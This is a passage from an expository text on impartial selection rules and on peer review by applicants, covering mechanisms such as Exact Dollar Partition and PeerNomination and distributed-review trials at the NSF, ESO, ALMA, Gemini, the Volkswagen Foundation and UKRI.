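The limit of 0.724 applies to a rule that must work for groups of every size. A rule that only has to work for large groups might still reach nearly 3/4. Alon and colleagues show that the guarantee approaches 1 as the number of prizes grows, using a rule that divides the agents into more subsets.

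Grant reviewers usually give scores, and funders have limited budgets. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (Cembrano, Klimm and Merino, 2024) extends a rule for choosing one winner to nominations with different weights and to limits on who can win together, such as a cap on total cost. The extended rule still guarantees that the winners' expected total weight of nominations is at least 1/4 of the highest total for any permitted group.

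### Measuring the shortfall in nominations

If a rule is judged by the winner's nominations as a fraction of the highest number anyone received, picking someone with no nominations over someone with one counts as a total failure, although the difference is only one nomination. Some researchers therefore measure the largest possible difference between the top score and the winner's. By this measure, Holzman and Moulin's majority rule with a default winner does fairly well, because the default agent wins only if nobody else has a clear majority, so the difference is at most about half the size of the group.

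*Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees* (2019) introduces rules with lotteries that do much better. When each agent makes one nomination, the shortfall grows no faster than the square root of the number of agents, so the bound is ten times as large for a group 100 times as large. Cembrano, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Impartial Selection with Additive Guarantees via Iterated Deletion*, match this bound without a lottery, as long as each agent makes only a few nominations. Rules without lotteries can therefore do well in large groups with a clear favourite, even though they guarantee almost none of the top score. But if agents may nominate as many others as they like, every rule without a lottery can pass over someone whom all the others nominate and choose nobody, or someone with no nominations.

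### Starting from a forecast

A principal often has some idea of who will get the most nominations, perhaps from an outside expert or a language model that isn't competing. In their 2025 paper on predictions, Cembrano and colleagues study how much an impartial rule should rely on such a prediction. They measure a rule's consistency, the fraction of the highest nomination count it guarantees when the prediction is right, and its robustness, the fraction it guarantees even when the prediction is wrong. Always choosing the predicted agent has a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 0.

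The rule adjusts the permutation mechanism. The principal chooses a number ρ between 1/2 and 1 as the predicted agent's position, and every other agent gets a random position between 0 and 1. A higher ρ puts the predicted agent later in the order, where more of its nominations count. The consistency is ρ and the robustness is 1 − ρ.

Both numbers appear when A's nomination of B is the only one. B still wins exactly when A comes before B. If the forecast correctly names B, B wins with probability ρ. If it wrongly names A, B wins only by landing after ρ, which happens with probability 1 − ρ. A principal who sets ρ at 0.8 gets 80 percent of the top score if the forecast is right, but may get only 20 percent if it is wrong.

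No impartial rule has a better trade-off. Suppose that A and B nominate each other and the forecast is A. If A withdraws its nomination, only A has a nomination and the forecast is right, so A's chance of winning must be at least the rule's consistency. If B withdraws instead, only B has a nomination and the forecast is wrong, so B's chance must be at least the rule's robustness. An agent's chance can't depend on its own nomination, so both bounds also hold when A and B nominate each other. The two chances can't sum to more than 1, so neither can consistency and robustness.

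The principal could also get this trade-off by tossing a weighted coin to choose between the predicted agent and the ordinary permutation mechanism, but that rule would often pass over an agent whom everybody else nominates. The adjusted rule picks such an agent unless that agent comes first or second in the order.

The trade-off between consistency and robustness is much milder when everyone makes exactly one nomination. Putting the predicted agent last then gives a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 1/2, compared with 2/3 for both without a forecast. With one or two winners and no lottery, the principal puts the two predicted agents at opposite ends of the fixed order. This raises consistency to 1 and leaves robustness at 1/2, the best possible without a forecast.

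The forecast must not depend on the agents' nominations. If a funder based next year's forecast on this year's ballots, applicants who planned to apply again would have a reason to withhold nominations from their likely rivals.

### Worst case or average?

A fixed jury guarantees nothing when agents may abstain, because all the nominations may go to jurors, who cannot win. Yet Niemeyer and Preusser's first theorem shows that some jury is the best impartial rule on average when there are three agents and the principal must give the good away. The theorem also covers nominations, because an agent's nominee can serve as its type and the number of nominations the agent receives as its value.

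Suppose three agents each independently nominate one of the other two. Agent 1 is equally likely to nominate agent 2 or agent 3, while agents 2 and 3 each nominate agent 1 a quarter of the time. The principal could make agent 1 the only juror, or draw one of the three agents at random and choose that agent's nominee.

| Rule | Winner's average number of nominations | Guaranteed fraction of the top score |
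|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 is always the juror | 1.75 | 1/2 |
| A randomly drawn agent is the juror | 1.54 | 5/6 |

Always using agent 1 is better on average because agent 1 seldom has many nominations, so little is lost by excluding it. The worst case is when both other agents nominate agent 1, which happens one time in sixteen. This case has little effect on the average, but it alone determines the guarantee.

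The same is true in general, because the random jury is a lottery over fixed juries and the permutation mechanism is a lottery over fixed orders. On average, the best fixed jury or order does at least as well as the lottery. Unlike lotteries that the principal draws after hearing the reports, these lotteries protect the principal only against being wrong about which nominations to expect.

In large groups the worst case can be extremely unlikely. Suppose each favourable impression in the line of forty applicants counts as a nomination. A jury made up of every second applicant fails completely if the only favourable impression among all 78 concerns a juror. Under the probabilities assumed for that example, the chance of this is less than one in a trillion.

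A guarantee is more useful when the principal has little basis for any beliefs, as in the first year of a new programme. *Impartial selection with prior information* (2021) takes a middle course. It assumes that the principal knows how likely each nomination is, or how popular each agent is, and studies how small the shortfall from the top score can then be. Its guarantees don't cover a principal whose information is wrong, which is the case robustness measures. Neither kind of guarantee covers merit, because even a rule that always picked the most nominated entrepreneur in Amravati could miss the ablest one if the neighbours didn't know who that was or nominated a relative instead.

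## Rules designed for reviewing grants and papers

Counting nominations works when people already know one another's merits, but a funder with a hundred proposals needs people to read them first. In 2009 the astronomer Michael Merrifield had three weeks to assess 113 applications for time on the European Southern Observatory's telescopes. Reading each for fifteen minutes and spending five more on a score and comments would take a full working week, followed by several days of meetings. In *Telescope time without tears* (2009), Merrifield and Saari, a mathematician who studies voting, proposed that applicants review one another's proposals and that those who review well get a better chance of winning.

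### A reward for agreeing with the others

The procedure has five steps:

1. Each applicant receives m rival proposals from the same subfield, none of which involves a conflict of interest.
2. The applicant ranks them in the order in which the whole community would rank them, even if that differs from the applicant's own preference.
3. Anyone who misses the deadline drops out of the competition.
4. The observatory merges the lists. A proposal gets m − 1 points for every first place, m − 2 for every second place and so on down to 0 for a last place. Dividing the total by m(m − 1) gives a score between 0 and 1.
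5. The observatory compares each applicant's list with the order of the same proposals in the merged list. Applicants whose lists match well move up a few places, and those whose lists match badly may move down.

Suppose four applicants compete for one slot. Each ranks the other three, giving two points for first place and one for second.

| Applicant | Ranking of the other three | Points received | Score |
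|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, B, D | 5 | 0.83 |
| B | A, C, D | 4 | 0.67 |
| C | A, B, D | 3 | 0.50 |
| D | B, A, C | 0 | 0 |

Before the fifth step, A is in first place, but only because A lied. A really thinks that B's proposal is better than C's. If A had said so, B would also have had five points and the two would have tied.

The fifth step penalizes A's lie. The merged list puts A's three rivals in the order B, C, D, while A's list puts B and C one place off each, a total disagreement of two places out of a possible four. The lists of B and C match the merged order exactly, so both rise relative to A.

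Merrifield and Saari simulated a competition among 100 applicants who could not tell apart proposals within ten places of each other. When each applicant ranked eight proposals, the errors in the merged list were about as large as this unavoidable uncertainty. They then let 10 percent of the applicants rank at random and 5 percent reverse their lists. Comparing each list with the merged one separated honest, careless and malicious reviewers fairly well, and leaving out the worst lists improved the result. Merrifield and Saari suggest moving applicants by up to ten places, because the ranking is no more precise than that. But a reviewer who reverses a whole list is much easier to catch than one who, like A, moves a single rival.

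### The National Science Foundation's trial

The NSF had applicants review one another's proposals to its Sensors and Sensing Systems programme for the deadline of 1 October 2013. According to NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals*, the programme director would sort the proposals into groups of about 25 to 40. Each applicant had 30 days to review and rank seven others in the group. An applicant who finished late lost the chance of a grant, and one who submitted two proposals had to review fourteen. No panel met, and the programme director used the rankings as advice when deciding whom to fund.

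The NSF gave a bonus that depended on how closely a list matched the merged one. Let Q be the total number of places by which a reviewer's list of seven differs from the merged order. Q is 0 for a perfect match and 24 for an exact reversal. The reviewer's own score then rises by

2a × (24 − Q) / 24,

where a is the range of scores in the group divided by the number of proposals, or roughly the gap between neighbours. A perfect list is therefore worth about two places. In the NSF's own example, a reviewer whose list is 18 places out gets a quarter of the maximum, or about half a place. If everybody reviews perfectly, everybody gets the same bonus and the order doesn't change.

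With three proposals to rank, the maximum disagreement is 4 instead of 24. In the example with four applicants, a is 0.83/4, or 0.21. B gets a bonus of 0.42 for a perfect list, and A gets half of that. A finishes with 1.04 and B with 1.08, so B wins the slot. Without the bonus, A would have won it by lying. If A had been honest, both would have received the full bonus and tied.

*A radical change in peer review*, a summary of a report in *Science*, says that the trial saved the programme managers time and the NSF money, and that the reviews seemed comparable in quality to those the NSF usually gets. *Innovations in Grant Peer Review* (Biddinger, 2024), an American Heart Association presentation, reports better reviews and also more submissions, which is surprising because the extra reading was meant to discourage frivolous ones. The trial doesn't show what the bonus contributed, because no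 group of applicants reviewed without one.

### What the bonus discourages

Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, simulated the NSF's rules for a group of 25 in which about 15 percent win grants. In the simulation, the fifth-best applicant, who is on the borderline, submitted a completely reversed ranking. This raised the applicant's chance of a grant by as much as 30 percent without the bonus, but lowered it by about 8 percent with the bonus.

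The bonus also had smaller side effects. It shifted some applicants' chances by about 4 percent even when everyone was honest and accurate, because the seven proposals each reviewer receives depend on luck. If several reviewers receive an average proposal alongside weak ones, they rank it first and it rises in the merged list. A reviewer who correctly ranks it in the middle of a stronger group then appears to be wrong. The bonus also hurts applicants who have good proposals but judge other people's work poorly.

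Naghizadeh and Liu tested only this one crude lie and left open whether a reviewer does best by being honest when the others are honest. A subtler lie can benefit the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer's honest list would match the merged order perfectly, but the reviewer moves the best of the seven proposals to the bottom. That proposal is now six places out, and each of the other six is one place out, so Q is 12 and the reviewer loses half the bonus, or about one place. The demoted proposal loses 6 of the 42 points that a proposal can receive, which is more than three places in a group of 25, where neighbouring scores are about 1/24 apart. An applicant who knew that this rival stood between them and the last grant would gain from the lie.

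A reviewer who sincerely believes that the proposal everyone else ranks last is the best of the seven also has a Q of 12 and loses one place, so honest disagreement reduces the bonus as much as spite does. To get the full bonus, a reviewer has to predict how the others will rank the proposals, and the NSF told applicants to rank them as they thought the group would. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* compares this to John Maynard Keynes's newspaper beauty contest, in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick.

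Perhaps the greatest concern for Merrifield and Saari was that the process would drift toward "conservative mediocrity", since supporting a long shot could put a reviewer at odds with the consensus. Their remedy was to tell all applicants to favour exciting speculative proposals, so that reviewers who supported one would be agreeing with the others. This might work for proposals that everybody recognises as exciting, but it doesn't help with one that only two of its seven reviewers understand. Biddinger reports an NSF programme officer's worry that applicants would foresee this and "play it safe" in their proposals.

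Honest reviewers can also hurt the best controversial proposals and help weaker ones. Naghizadeh and Liu simulated a proposal that half of its reviewers tend to rate about five places too high and the other half about five places too low. If it is the third best of 25, its chances fall, because enthusiasts can hardly rank it any higher while sceptics can push it below the line. If it is the ninth best, its chances rise, because it would normally fail and the enthusiasts sometimes lift it over the line. This happens because the rule adds up ranks, so dropping the bonus wouldn't fix it, and impartial rules that add up ranks have the same problem. The bonus also penalises people who happen to review a controversial proposal, since they disagree with one another.

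Two applicants who cooperate can do more harm than one who lies alone. In another simulation, the eighth-best applicant reviewed the sixth best, ranked that proposal first and reversed the order of the rest. The sixth best's chance of a grant rose by close to 30 percent, while the reviewer's fell by only 0.3 percent because it was low to begin with. Naghizadeh and Liu point out that someone could even submit a hopeless proposal just to be able to vote for a good one. The NSF's procedure made such cooperation easier by showing every applicant the full list of competitors so that they could declare conflicts of interest. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest collecting the conflicts before revealing the list, never letting two applicants review each other, and having experts check the top-ranked proposals.

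### Keeping reviewers out of their own contest

Without a bonus, A again benefits from lying. A funder that wants to prevent this without paying a bonus can use the partition idea from the work on nominations and divide the applicants into groups. Applicants review only proposals from other groups, and the marks from those reviews determine the winners in each group.

The funder must also decide how many grants each group gets. If it fixes equal numbers in advance, a group with several of the best proposals gets no more than the others. If it lets the marks decide, reviewers may mark other groups harshly to win more grants for their own. Exact Dollar Partition, which Haris Aziz and colleagues set out in *Strategyproof Peer Selection*, solves this by giving every reviewer one point to divide among the proposals they read. Each group's share of the grants equals its share of all the points.

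In the paper's example, eight people in four pairs compete for five prizes, and each reviews two people from other pairs. The table shows how the points are distributed.

| Pair | Points received by its members | Pair's share of the five prizes | Chance of a second prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.98, B 0.97 | 1.22 | 22.0% |
| 2 | C 1.45, D 0.50 | 1.22 | 21.8% |
| 3 | E 0.55, F 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.7% |
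| 4 | G 0.84, H 1.64 | 1.55 | 54.5% |

A share such as 1.22 prizes can't be awarded exactly, so the rule randomly rounds each share up or down so that every pair gets its exact share on average. Here every pair gets one prize, and a draw with the chances in the last column decides which pair gets the fifth prize.

A's report can't affect A's result. A has to hand out exactly one point, all of it outside pair 1, so pair 1's points and share are the same whatever A does. That share rounds up with probability 0.22, its fractional part, however the remaining points are divided among the other pairs. If reviewers could hand out as many points as they liked, A could raise pair 1's share by giving out fewer. For the same reason, the rule treats a reviewer who gives everyone zero as having split the point equally.

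The fifth prize shows the drawback of impartiality. A simple count would give it to B, who has 0.97 points. Under Exact Dollar Partition, G gets it more than half the time with only 0.84, because G is paired with H, the strongest candidate. The effect should be smaller in large groups, where a single strong member has less influence on the total. In the paper's simulations, the rule picked high-quality candidates more often and more consistently than the earlier impartial rules, including the credible subset mechanism.

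Conferences add a complication because authors share papers. If Chen wrote one paper with Okafor and Okafor wrote another with Silva, a review by Chen must not affect any paper by Okafor, and so on along the chain. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review*, by Yichong Xu and colleagues, divides people into two groups and keeps everyone connected by a chain of joint papers in the same group. Each group reviews the other's papers, and the organisers merge the two rankings in a pattern fixed beforehand. If one group has 60 papers and the other 40, the first might fill three of every five places. This is simpler than Exact Dollar Partition, but a group with unusually good papers gets no extra places.

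Partitioning also requires a field that can be divided into sets with no links between them. In many fields a few well-connected authors link almost everybody, so the organisers have to bar those authors from reviewing and lose some of the people best placed to judge. Any partition can cause a similar problem in small specialties. If the twelve coral groups formed four sets of three, the only other specialist in a technique might be in the same set as the proposal that uses it, and so could not review it.

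### Letting the number of winners vary

PeerNomination, which Nicholas Mattei, Paolo Turrini and Stanislav Zhydkov proposed in 2020, does not require dividing applicants into groups. Suppose 100 applicants compete for about 20 grants and each reviews seven proposals. One fifth of seven is 1.4, so each reviewer always nominates the proposal they rank first and nominates the second with probability 0.4. A proposal wins if more than half of its seven reviewers nominate it.

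Under PeerNomination, applicants can't affect their own results, because only their reviewers' nominations count. They also gain nothing by voting down a rival, since a rival's rejection doesn't free a place for anyone. In the earlier theory, giving an agent the good conflicted with using its information because only one agent could win. PeerNomination removes this conflict by not fixing the number of winners. In its proposers' tests, it was more accurate than the earlier impartial rules, including those that divide people into groups.

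The funder no longer knows in advance how much it will spend. In the example, reviewers who all judged perfectly would choose about 17 winners on average, because a good proposal sometimes lands in a strong pile and misses out. Mattei and colleagues correct for this by letting each reviewer nominate slightly more, but the number still varies from round to round. A conference deciding which papers to accept can tolerate this variation, as can a funder that can carry money over to next year. But a telescope has a fixed number of nights, and if its managers trimmed the list of winners by comparing their nominations, reviewers would again be tempted to mark down rivals.

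### Who will read carefully?

None of these impartial rules gives applicants a reason to read the proposals carefully. Reading seven can take two working days, and without some reward, applicants would have reason to skimp even if it took much less time.

Disqualifying applicants who review late helps only partly, because an applicant can meet the deadline by ranking the seven proposals at random. The rule is compatible with impartiality as long as any complete report is accepted, since an applicant's chance then depends on whether they submit a report, not on what it contains.

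The consensus bonus rewards care, because someone who hasn't read the proposals will usually disagree with those who have. But it breaks impartiality, and it gives some applicants more incentive than others. Merrifield and Saari note that a few places in the ranking matter only to proposals in the middle, since those at the top will win and those at the bottom will lose either way. An applicant who expects to be near the top or bottom therefore has little more reason to read carefully than under an impartial rule.

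A funder could reward good reviews without changing reviewers' chances in the current competition, so the rule for awarding the grants can remain impartial. Naghizadeh and Liu mention lighter reviewing duties in later rounds as a reward and limits on future submissions as a penalty. However, the funder would have to guess how much applicants care about these, and limits on submissions affect their chances of winning later grants. The funder would also need a way to recognise a good review. If it used agreement with the consensus, reviewers would again do best by guessing what the others will say, even though their reviews could not affect their own proposals in the current round. The truth serum that Hussam and colleagues tried in Amravati was meant to prevent such guessing.

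### Passing on part of every grant

Johan Bollen and colleagues at Indiana University suggested funding research without proposals or reviews. In their scheme, often called self-organised funding, every researcher receives the same basic sum each year and must pass on a fixed share of everything they receive to other researchers of their choice. Researchers whom many colleagues support receive more and so have more to pass on. Everyone chooses based on what they already know of one another's work, so nobody has to read anything extra.

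The Indiana group's case rests partly on the cost of writing proposals. A proposal that takes four professors four weeks costs about $30,000 in labour. With success rates below 20 percent, a team needs about five attempts, or $150,000 of labour, to win a grant, while the average NSF grant was $128,000 a year. This comparison overstates the waste because a grant may run for several years, but the waste is still large.

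Science (2014) reported the group's simulation, which used citations in 37 million papers over 20 years. The researchers assumed that scientists would pass money to the people they cite, in proportion to how often they cite them, and got a pattern of funding similar to that of the NSF and the National Institutes of Health. This suggests that the scheme would spread money about as equally as the present system does, but it doesn't show that the money would go to better research. Citing somebody is free, and scientists may choose differently when they are giving away money.

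The scheme isn't impartial either, because a researcher's gift can come back to them. Suppose the basic sum is $100,000 a year, the share to pass on is one half, and two researchers each receive another $20,000 a year from admirers. If they give their half to strangers who never give them anything, each keeps $60,000. If they give only to each other, the amounts build up until each receives $240,000 a year, passes on half and keeps $120,000. A ban on gifts between close colleagues would stop the simplest version of this, but three or four researchers could still send money round in a circle.

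### Thirty thousand papers

Large computer science conferences now have the same problem as Merrifield had with his file, but on a much larger scale. Submissions to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, estimate that reviewing the 2026 papers took 184,000 hours of experts' time. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave some papers to two separate committees, and the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted. Some conferences have responded to the growth in submissions by limiting how many papers each author, or each newcomer, may submit. In simulations by Arbuzov and colleagues, the limits now in use save little work and select no better papers.

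They propose a staged review in which each submission names one of its authors as a reader:

1. An AI system turns back papers with unclear writing or basic errors, about a fifth of the total. This step is optional.
2. The AI drafts a short summary of each remaining paper in a fixed format, and the authors correct and approve it.
3. Readers sort summaries in sets of ten from best to worst. Each paper goes through twenty such sorts by different people.
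4. The top 30 percent of submissions get three full reviews, which check the claims and help to settle the final order.

In the simulations, this takes 3.4 hours of experts' time per submission instead of 6. It accepts 95.5 percent of the papers that really belong between the top 3 and the top 10 percent, compared with 74 percent under the present system. The main result assumes that people judge a paper as reliably from its summary as from a full review, but no one has measured how well they judge from summaries. If sorting were three times as noisy, the share accepted would be 85.8 percent, still higher than today. The drawback for authors is that most rejected papers would no longer receive a written review.

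Arbuzov and colleagues leave strategic sorting out of their model and name partition rules as a defence against it. The conference's size already gives strong protection, which a small grant programme does not have. A reader sorts at most twenty summaries in a round, so someone who ranked every rival unfairly could push down only twenty of some 30,000 papers, and each of those would have nineteen other sorts to offset the damage.

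Having many readers doesn't make each one careful. The proposal has no bonus for agreement, and a reader who sorts ten summaries at random in five minutes faces no penalty unless the organisers impose one. They could compare each reader's sorts with the others', as Arbuzov and colleagues suggest for checking how well people judge, but penalising disagreement would bring back the incentive to guess the consensus. Arbuzov and colleagues also say that twenty quick sorts may favour work that is easy to summarise and hard to dispute. Their simulations can't test for this because none of the simulated papers divides its readers into admirers and sceptics.

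## Trials of review by applicants at telescopes and research funders

Observatories have tested Merrifield and Saari's idea the longest. Their applicants all work in one field and can usually understand one another's proposals. Research funders took up the idea later, and both call it distributed peer review. The three observatories with the most experience kept the rule that disqualifies applicants who fail to review, but left out the reward for agreeing with the consensus. Neither these observatories nor the German foundation behind the best-documented trial at a funder adopted an impartial rule, so reviewers could in principle improve their own chances by marking down a rival.

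### A monthly competition at Gemini

The Gemini Observatory, which has one telescope in Hawaii and another in Chile, wanted astronomers to get data within weeks of having an idea, rather than many months later. Its Fast Turnaround programme, which Mason, Côté and colleagues (2014) set out in *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program*, takes proposals every month. It began in 2015 with up to a tenth of the observing time on one telescope. Volunteer panels could not practically meet every month, so each applicant reviews up to about ten rival proposals within two weeks.

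Gemini first tried the method in 2014 with astronomers who had just applied for ordinary observing time through its Canadian office. Of the 29 invited, nine agreed and eight reviewed. They marked one another's proposals from 1 (strongest) to 5, and the proposal with the best average was guaranteed up to ten hours of high-priority time. Canada's usual committee ranked the same nine proposals. The two that the applicants ranked highest came third and fourth on the committee's list, and the committee ranked the same three lowest as the applicants did. With so few proposals, this is only weak evidence that the two methods agree.

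The competition was small enough that a reviewer could gain by marking a rival dishonestly. No proposal had more than eight marks, so giving a strong rival a 5 instead of a 2 worsened its average by at least 0.375. Gemini's policy was to expect reviewers to behave ethically and watch for exceptions. Reviewers had to declare conflicts of interest, staff read the reviews, and the software could discard the highest and lowest marks. None of the participants was more than "mildly concerned" about devious reviewers. Six of the seven who gave feedback opposed penalising people whose marks differed from the group's, because this would hurt beginners and honest dissenters.

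### Two verdicts on the same proposals at ESO

The European Southern Observatory (ESO), whose many applications had prompted Merrifield's proposal, ran a larger comparison in 2018. 172 astronomers volunteered to review eight proposals each, while ESO's ordinary panels judged the same proposals (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020, *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning*). Only the panels' verdicts counted, so the experiment shows how applicants judge when they have nothing to gain by lying.

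At ESO, three panel members first mark each proposal at home. The panel then drops the weakest and meets to discuss the rest. Kerzendorf and colleagues divided the proposals into quarters by rank and measured how much of the top quarter in one ranking also appeared in the top quarter of another. Chance alone would give an overlap of 25 percent.

| Whose top quarters | Overlap |
|---|---|
| One applicant's and another's | 33% |
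| Three applicants' and three other applicants' | 41% |
| Three panel members' and three others', before any meeting | 45% |
| All the applicants' and the panel's, before its meeting | 37% |
| The panel's before its meeting and the same panel's afterwards | 56% |
| All the applicants' and the panel's, after its meeting | 26% |

Applicants agreed with one another about as well as panel members did before the panel met. Their agreement with the panel was 37 percent, lower than the 51 percent that a simulation of ESO's reviewers predicted. But the simulated figure varied by about 11 points between runs, so the shortfall may be due to chance.

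After the panel met, its top quarter overlapped with the applicants' top quarter hardly more than a random selection would have. That comparison covers only 136 proposals because the panel had already dropped 36, and the weakest proposals are usually the easiest to agree on. Even among those that remained, the applicants and the panel shared 44 percent of the bottom quarter. The panel also replaced nearly half of its own top quarter at the meeting. The discussion may have corrected mistakes or given more weight to the most persuasive members, and the comparison can't distinguish the two.

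Most participants liked the result. Sixty-two found the applicants' comments more helpful than those they had received from panels, 66 found them about as good and 18 found them worse. Only 22 thought outside experts were essential. However, 75 said they had struggled with proposals outside their own field and might not always have been fair, and another 16 thought they might have been unintentionally unfair.

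ESO has used distributed review for real decisions since 2022. Up to 2025 it covered requests for less than 16 hours, which are about half of all proposals but only 20 percent of the observing time, according to Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues (2025). In the first round, 379 reviewers graded 435 proposals. Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues (2023), in *The First Results of Distributed Peer Review at ESO Show Promising Outcomes*, found that the reviewers' grades were statistically similar to those panel members gave before discussion, and that career stage made no significant difference. Applicants have rated the comments more useful than panels' comments, and students' comments did at least as well as senior astronomers'.

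In 2018, nobody in one group of 60 volunteers reviewed a proposal for the telescope they had applied to use. ESO ranks proposals separately for each telescope, so in a real competition this way of assigning reviews would remove most of the reason to mark rivals down, much as the partition rules do. ESO's *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* sets out the current rules, under which reviewers come from all the eligible applicants in the same cycle. ESO excludes colleagues and co-applicants, hides names and gives each proposal up to ten reviewers, whose sets of proposals overlap as little as possible. Reviewers must also say if they are direct competitors, but somebody who meant to harm a rival would presumably not disclose it.

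### A thousand reviewers at ALMA

The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a group of radio telescopes in Chile, has taken review by applicants furthest. By 2019 its 25 review panels needed 158 astronomers, who typically read 75 proposals each. In 2021 it moved the smaller requests to distributed review, in which each team names one member to rank ten proposals from best to worst. Since 2022 it has used this method for everything except its largest programmes, which make up about 2 percent of proposals. Reviewers can read the other reviewers' anonymous comments and then revise their rankings, but they change only 6.5 percent of the rankings.

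Nearly all applicants complete their reviews. Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process*, report that reviewers returned 1,492 of 1,497 sets of reviews by the first deadline. After a short grace period, ALMA rejected only one proposal for lack of a review. They share the worry that a consensus bonus would punish honest disagreement.

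Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, compared eight rounds of panels with five rounds of distributed review, covering more than 20,000 proposals. No proposal in the comparison went through both systems, so they looked for changes in the overall patterns. Two applicants who ranked the same two proposals put them in the same order about 56 or 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Panel members agreed no more often before they met. After meeting, they agreed 63 to 71 percent of the time, but they had heard one another's opinions by then, so this doesn't show that a second panel would have reached the same view.

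In distributed review, about 26 percent of proposals came first on one reviewer's list and last on another's. Carpenter and Corvillón used old panel scores to simulate panel members ranking proposals in sets of ten, and found almost the same level of disagreement. Even with scores from after the panels' discussions, 17 percent of proposals in the simulation had both a first and a last place. Distributed review made this disagreement visible to applicants, who now see all ten rankings instead of one agreed report.

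Rankings followed much the same pattern under distributed review at ALMA as under panels. Teams led from North America and Europe ranked above average, and first-time applicants ranked lowest. The top 15 percent of proposals covered 87 percent of the scientific topics in both periods. The most experienced applicants lost some of their advantage, but the decline began in 2019, when ALMA still used panels and first shuffled the order of names on proposals. East Asian applicants have improved steadily since the second round of distributed review. One possible reason is that each team now sees ten competing proposals a year, but Chilean teams see them too and have not improved. ALMA also introduced full anonymity together with distributed review, so nobody can separate the two effects.

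In 2025 ALMA asked reviewers to rate other reviewers' comments without seeing who had written them or how the writers had ranked the proposal. They rated 54 percent as high quality, 36 percent as adequate and 10 percent as low. If low-quality reviews are distributed at random, an applicant who receives ten reviews has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one of low quality. Of the eligible reviewers, 21 percent took part, and they were more diligent reviewers than the rest.

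### The Volkswagen Foundation's two routes

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private research funder in Germany, ran its trial in the 2024 round of a programme for new research in the humanities and cultural studies. Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2025) evaluated it in *Applicants as Reviewers*, Working Paper 17 of the Research on Research Institute (RoRI). All 140 proposals went through two selection processes. In the first, 323 applicants each read four or five short, anonymous proposals, scored each one overall and on each criterion, and wrote a comment on it. The foundation then ranked the proposals by a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the most extreme scores. In the second, staff drew up a shortlist, and a panel of eight reviewed the shortlisted proposals and met to choose among them.

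The applicants picked ten proposals and the panel picked eleven, and three were on both lists. Two random selections of those sizes would share fewer than one proposal on average, so the two methods agreed a little more than chance would predict. The Volkswagen Foundation's *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)* reports that eight of the applicants' ten choices had reached the panel's final stage, so most of the disagreement was about which of the good proposals were best.

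The applicants' own list was also unstable. When Butters and colleagues repeated the selection with each of 500 random samples of the reviews, an average of 5.49 of the ten winners won again. These samples reuse the original reviews, so a new set of reviewers would probably agree with the first set even less.

Differences between proposals accounted for 8.87 percent of the variation in scores, while differences in how generously reviewers mark accounted for 20.04 percent. Each proposal had about ten reviews. If the remaining variation is independent noise in each review, about half of the variation in average scores came from differences between proposals and the other half from chance.

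Stafford, one of the evaluators, goes further and argues that no number of extra reviews would produce a stable ranking, perhaps because reviewers apply different standards. The variance figures don't quite support this. As long as reviewers come from the same pool, an average over enough of them should settle down, even if they disagree about what matters. But it would take about 90 reviews per proposal for nine tenths of the variation in the averages to come from differences between proposals, and each applicant would have to write about 40, so a funder couldn't realistically get a stable ranking this way.

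Under this method, an applicant spent about 60 percent less time on reviewing than a panel member, or 87 percent less if the panel meeting is included. Each proposal received at least three times as much reading time as usual. But on these figures, the 323 applicants together spent about sixteen times as long reading as the eight panellists did. A funder that struggles to find reviewers may think this worthwhile, but an applicant with a small chance of a grant may not.

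Before the trial, 74 percent of the applicants surveyed trusted the method to be fair and to fund the best research, according to RoRI (2024). Afterwards, 83 percent of funded applicants and 60 percent of unfunded ones were positive about taking part in such a call again. In interviews, 20 applicants, panellists and foundation staff raised concerns about the work the method gave applicants, the lack of discussion and reviewers' expertise. But reviewers from distant disciplines didn't score proposals higher or lower on average than those from closer ones.

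### Faster decisions in Britain

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, tried distributed review through its Metascience Unit, which tests ways of funding research. The trial covered fellowships to study the social science of AI, so the applicants probably knew enough to judge one another's plans. According to RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*, the trial more than halved the review time and raised participation among reviewers, and UKRI intends to use the method more widely.

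Speed has become more important since then. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) describes eight changes that UKRI is making to cope with rising numbers of applications, which AI tools have made easier to write. UKRI has also promised to cut its processing times sharply by 2031. When applicants review one another's proposals, the supply of reviewers grows with the number of proposals. This is a good reason to use distributed review, but it isn't evidence that the resulting choices are sound.

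Published successes may also make review by applicants look better than it is. The US National Institute of Food and Agriculture ran a pilot in 2016, but Kerzendorf and colleagues note that it had not published the results.

### What agreement with a panel measures

Panels disagree with each other too. Stafford mentions a study with the Dutch research council in which two panels judged the same proposals and agreed only slightly better than chance. At ESO in 2018, two sets of three panel members would have had less than half of their top quarter of proposals in common. It would therefore be surprising if distributed review closely matched a panel's choices, since a second panel wouldn't. Three shared winners out of a possible ten in the Volkswagen trial is a disappointing result, but much less so given that the applicants' own method, if repeated, would have picked only five or six of the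 same winners.

Reviewers elsewhere agree with one another somewhat more. Svege (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found moderate reliability, with funder averages between 0.50 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Only 3.1 percent of the disagreement came from stable habits of individual reviewers. Most of it depended on the application or had no identifiable source, so training reviewers or removing the occasional harsh marker would probably do little to reduce it.

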